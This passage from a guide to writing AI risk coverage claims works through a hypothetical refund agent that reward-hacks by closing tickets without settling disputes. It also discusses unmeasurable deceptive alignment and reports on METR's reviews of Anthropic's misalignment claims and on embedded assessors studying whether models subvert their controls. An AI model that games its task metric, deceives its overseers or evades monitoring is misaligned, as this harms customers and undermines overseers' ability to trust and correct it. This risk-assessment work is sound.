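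Verbs such as "addresses" and "manages" are too vague to commit the author to a specific claim. Authors also list as controls some decisions that leave the harm as likely as before. A manager can accept a risk under ISO 42001, and a company can insure against one, but Ziosi and colleagues exclude both from their definition of mitigation because neither reduces harm. The row can mention these decisions, but not as controls.

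### 4. Separate process evidence from model-level evidence

The process evidence for the retailer's check includes the test plan, the date managers approved the pass mark, and the release decision. The model-level evidence is what the checkers found. A single test report often contains both, so an author who cites only "test report, 18 November" shows that a test took place but not how the agent performed.

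The developer's results should go on a separate line because they describe the underlying model, which may behave differently with the retailer's instructions and tools, or even under another name.

If there is no model-level evidence, the author should write "none", because a reader can't tell whether a blank means nobody tested the model or somebody forgot to fill in the box.

Process evidence is valuable in its own right, though. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on its model. For example, a company might have an excellent monitor that covers only some of its deployments. No test of the model would reveal that gap, so someone would have to examine the company to find it.

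### 5. Record the access the testers had

Readers need to know whether the testers saw outputs, reasoning traces, training data or weights. They also need to know who the testers were, how long they had, and whether the company could change or withhold their findings.

The row should also identify the versions of the model and the risk taxonomy. Eticas ties its published result to a dated version of GPT-4 and to version 2.0.0 of its own taxonomy. Someone who finds the result in two years can still work out what Eticas tested, even though it has since renamed the risk in version 3.0.0.

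Speeki passes on two useful recommendations from the Berkeley profile, which are to use outside testers with no stake in a good result and to test a model both before and after adding safety measures. Without the earlier test, a company can't tell whether a good score comes from the model or from a filter that happened to catch everything in the trial.

Training on similar cases can inflate the score, but authors often forget to record whether the developer did this. A retailer usually won't know, and should say that it doesn't.

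### 6. Say what result would have counted against the claim

The retailer's poor row has no such result. To get one, the retailer could decide in advance to release the new version only if no more than three of 150 randomly chosen tickets were wrongly closed. The author can then work out what the check would catch, assuming the checkers recognise every error.

| True share of tickets wrongly closed | Chance that the agent passes |
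|---|---|
| 1% | 94% |
| 2% | 65% |
| 5% | 5% |

A pass is strong evidence against an error rate of 5% but weak evidence against a rate of 2%. To rule out 2%, the retailer would have to read more tickets.

Campos and colleagues would also set a threshold for the control. They pair a *key risk indicator*, a measurable sign of how large a risk is, with a *key control indicator*, a measurable sign of how well the mitigation works. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to reach a matching threshold to keep the overall risk within what the company tolerates.

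Suppose the agent closes 10,000 tickets a month and the retailer will tolerate 20 wrongful closures that nobody corrects. A second model screens every closure and passes suspicious ones to staff. If the agent wrongly closes a share *r* of tickets, the screen and the staff together have to catch at least

1 − 20 / (10,000 × *r*)

of the errors. That is 80% if *r* is 1%, and 90% if *r* is 2%. Staff can measure the catch rate by slipping in tickets that they know the agent should have left open. If the rate comes out at 85% when the agent's error rate is 2%, the claim has failed, whatever the minutes of the monthly review say.

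This step fails if the author sets the pass mark after seeing the results, or chooses a measure that a failing agent would still pass. The ticket-reopening rate was such a measure, since it stayed low because customers had given up.

### 7. Name the gap, an owner and an expiry date

Every check misses something, and the author should name the gap, as Eticas does under its rule of named gaps. It also helps to say what kind of gap it is. Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in their field into three kinds: researchers don't agree on the science or technique, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or people agree on what to do but haven't done it properly. A retailer that has never telephoned a customer to check a closed ticket has a gap of the last kind and could fix it next week, so the entry needs a deadline. If researchers don't yet have a method, the entry needs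 a review date instead.

The owner should be one person. Campos and colleagues define a *risk owner* as the person responsible for managing a particular risk. Companies often name a committee instead, and each member can then assume that someone else is watching the risk. The owner also needs the authority to withdraw the agent, or a quick way to reach someone who has it.

A coverage claim should lapse when the retailer or its supplier changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the refund policy. It also needs a final date, because the retailer might not hear about a change its supplier makes. Claims commonly use the expiry date of the ISO 42001 certificate, but that can be three years away.

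If a company updates its model every month, its rows would nearly always be out of date, and readers ought to know that. The company can reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand on a shorter check for minor updates.

### The rewritten row

Here is the retailer's row after all seven steps. The details are invented.

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | Reward hacking: the refund agent closes tickets without settling the dispute. Cause unknown. The retailer's instructions don't mention closing tickets. |
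| Relation to ISO 42001 | The ticket check is one way to carry out A.6.2.4, which neither mentions reward hacking nor requires this check. |
| What the check does | It can reveal wrongful closures before full release. It doesn't prevent them. |
| Process evidence | Managers approved the test plan and pass mark on 2 November 2026 and the release on 20 November. |
| Model-level evidence | Checkers found 2 wrongful closures in 150 randomly chosen tickets. The true rate could be as high as about 4%. |
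| Access | Four complaints staff, who don't manage the agent, read conversations, receipts and refund logs from a two-week trial with real customers. They called customers when the record was unclear. They had no reasoning traces, training data or weights, and don't know whether the developer trained the model on similar cases. |
| Result that would have counted against the claim | Four or more wrongful closures. An agent with a 5% error rate would produce this about 95% of the time. |
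| Gap | The check could easily miss an error rate of 2%. It doesn't cover kinds of customer absent from the trial, and it isn't a test for deceptive alignment. |
| Owner | The head of complaints, who can withdraw the agent. |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, instructions, tools or refund policy, and 31 May 2027 at the latest. |

This supports the limited outcome coverage claim that the retailer would probably have found reward hacking if it affected at least one ticket in 20. If the crosswalk has room for only one sentence, the cell could read "A November 2026 check found 2 wrongful closures in 150 tickets; the result lapses when the model changes" and link to the full entry.

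### When nobody can measure the failure

The retailer couldn't write a similar row for deceptive alignment, because it has no test that a deceptively aligned agent would reliably fail. NIST's Measure 1.1 asks organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. Speeki advises recording such a limitation in the risk register, with compensating controls and a commitment to revisit the question as the field develops. An honest entry might read:

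> Deceptive alignment cannot currently be measured. The retailer has no reliable way to tell an agent that shares its aims from one that pretends to, and no access to the model's weights or training data. A person approves every refund above £200, and the payment system blocks the agent after £5,000 of refunds in a day. The agent can't change either limit. The limits don't reveal deception, and they don't protect customers whose valid claims the agent rejects. The head of payments will review this entry when the model changes, when the developer publishes new test results, and by 31 May 2027.

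A coverage claim must distinguish risks that cannot be measured from risks the organisation has chosen not to measure. The retailer could measure wrongful closures with some staff time and telephone calls. If it listed reward hacking under "cannot be measured", it would be presenting a decision not to spend money as a scientific limit.

In its first year, this kind of record may well be what Speeki calls "an act of governance honesty". But the sentence about having no reliable test would be true of almost any company that uses a language model, so a buyer can't use it to choose between two suppliers. It is also easy to copy from one year to the next. By the third year, the entry could still have an owner and a review date even if nobody at the company had thought about it since the first.

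The compensating controls are the most useful part of the entry. A £5,000 limit is specific to this retailer, and an auditor can test it by trying to exceed it. A buyer can also ask what the company decided differently because it couldn't measure the risk, such as keeping the agent away from large refunds or delaying a release. If it decided nothing differently, the entry is probably a formality.

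Even a formal entry helps somewhat in a published crosswalk, because it replaces a misleading match between deceptive alignment and a measurement clause. It helps much less in a register that only the auditor reads.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claims

A developer can produce much stronger evidence than a retailer, and can let outsiders examine it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about catastrophic harm from misaligned models into eight main claims and states the strength of most of them. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that it hasn't noticed. If they did, it thinks catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

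Anthropic also lists limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, that probably weakens both experience with earlier models and the results of an alignment assessment, which are two of the four reasons for "very unlikely".

METR published a review of this argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all its conclusions.

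The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the methods behind it would have revealed a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

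Writing "METR agreed that risk was low" beside a monitoring control would quote METR fairly but still mislead readers, because METR reached that conclusion largely in spite of the monitoring. The reason risk is low also determines when the claim expires. If risk is low because the models can't do enough harm, the claim should lapse when Anthropic builds a more capable model, even if every safeguard stays in place. Campos and colleagues expected developers to end up in this position. They noted in 2025 that few mitigations existed for the most consequential risks, so a model's capabilities were the main thing a developer could vary.

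In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but relied on later evidence, including its own evaluations. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. Part of Anthropic's argument rested on a staff survey with a small sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

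METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and covers the August report's section on the same subject. It again accepts that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A buyer who counted these reviews as three endorsements would have missed this possible warning.

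### Embedded assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in autumn 2026 that outside assessors would work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a six-person team from METR and compares the team to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

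OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The work described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes much closer to the alignment failures in a crosswalk than an ISO 42001 audit does. Six staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

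Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Almost nobody outside a developer has been able to check how well such evaluations work.

Apollo Research argues that working inside the company is necessary because outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, a misaligned model could already have caused harm inside the company, for instance by tampering with its successor's training.

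OpenAI's version gives outside researchers less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. He offered "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI gave them access voluntarily.

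Giving an assessor more access doesn't necessarily let the public see more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data about how far AI is speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe which important evidence it couldn't discuss.

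| Assessment | What the assessors could see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of misalignment claims | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR's November assessment of AI research | The private risk report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
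| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | Training, evaluations and internal use, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays; Apollo Research can explain the limits of its work |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment evaluations, for six weeks | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

The right to disclose limits is very useful to readers. If METR had left out the redacted evidence without saying so, its conclusions would have looked better or less well supported than they were, and outsiders could not have known which.

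Ajeya Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should go further and publish as much of their evidence as they can. She says outsiders should be able to judge the evidence for themselves, and that they need to see it to tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. This is a strong argument in a field without settled methods, where readers have little reason to defer to anyone's judgement. Companies can fairly reply, as Anthropic does, that some of the information could help malicious actors. Protecting a lead over competitors, which was the reason for the redactions in November, is a weaker reason to withhold evidence about safety.

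### Assurance levels and open problems

When assessments differ in access and limits, readers will want a short way to compare them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. A crosswalk author could put the level beside the result in each row.

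Stating an audit's level would be better than saying "independently audited", which could describe anything from METR's November assessment to a brief review of the company's policies. But the level summarises only how thorough the audit was, so readers would still need to know what the auditors found and which model they examined. They could misread a high level as a good result, much as they could misread the strength scores in the Secure Controls Framework.

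Even the most thorough audit is limited by the methods available, and Cotra writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She considers most of the companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove, so she thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. METR's experience at Anthropic supports this, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it.

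Ziosi and colleagues find unresolved questions at every stage of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose models, from deciding what a system is for to judging how much risk is acceptable. They identify who is best placed to work on each question but deliberately offer no solutions. They also warn that a short list of open problems in an area may mean only that few people have studied it. Similarly, a company that names one gap in the alignment section of its register may have closed all the others, or it may have barely looked for gaps.

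METR's October review concerns catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models. Even if METR had found the argument flawless, the review wouldn't have shown the retailer that an agent built on one of those models treats people fairly when they ask for a refund.

### What a small deployer can truthfully claim

A small company that buys access to a model will probably never see its weights or training data. It can still make several useful claims, because it controls the setting in which the agent works:

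- what the agent did in a random sample of real cases, with the dates and the model version
- which limits the agent can't exceed, and when somebody last tried to make it exceed them
- how quickly staff can stop the agent halfway through a task, and when they last did so
- what the developer or outside assessors have published about the underlying model, and that the company hasn't checked it

Whoever writes the coverage claim can't truthfully say that the model has no hidden aims, or that it would accept being switched off in every situation. They also shouldn't write that the developer "has tested for" deceptive alignment without describing the test and its results.

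A small sample without errors is only weak evidence about future performance. Suppose a shop's agent handles 40 refund requests a month and the owner checks every one. If the owner finds no errors in the first month, they can claim that the agent handled those 40 requests correctly. But an agent with a 7% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of handling 40 requests without a mistake. After six months without an error, the owner could rule out error rates much above 1.2% with about 95% confidence. If the supplier replaced the model at the end of the fourth month, however, only the last 80 requests count, and that limit rises to nearly 4%.
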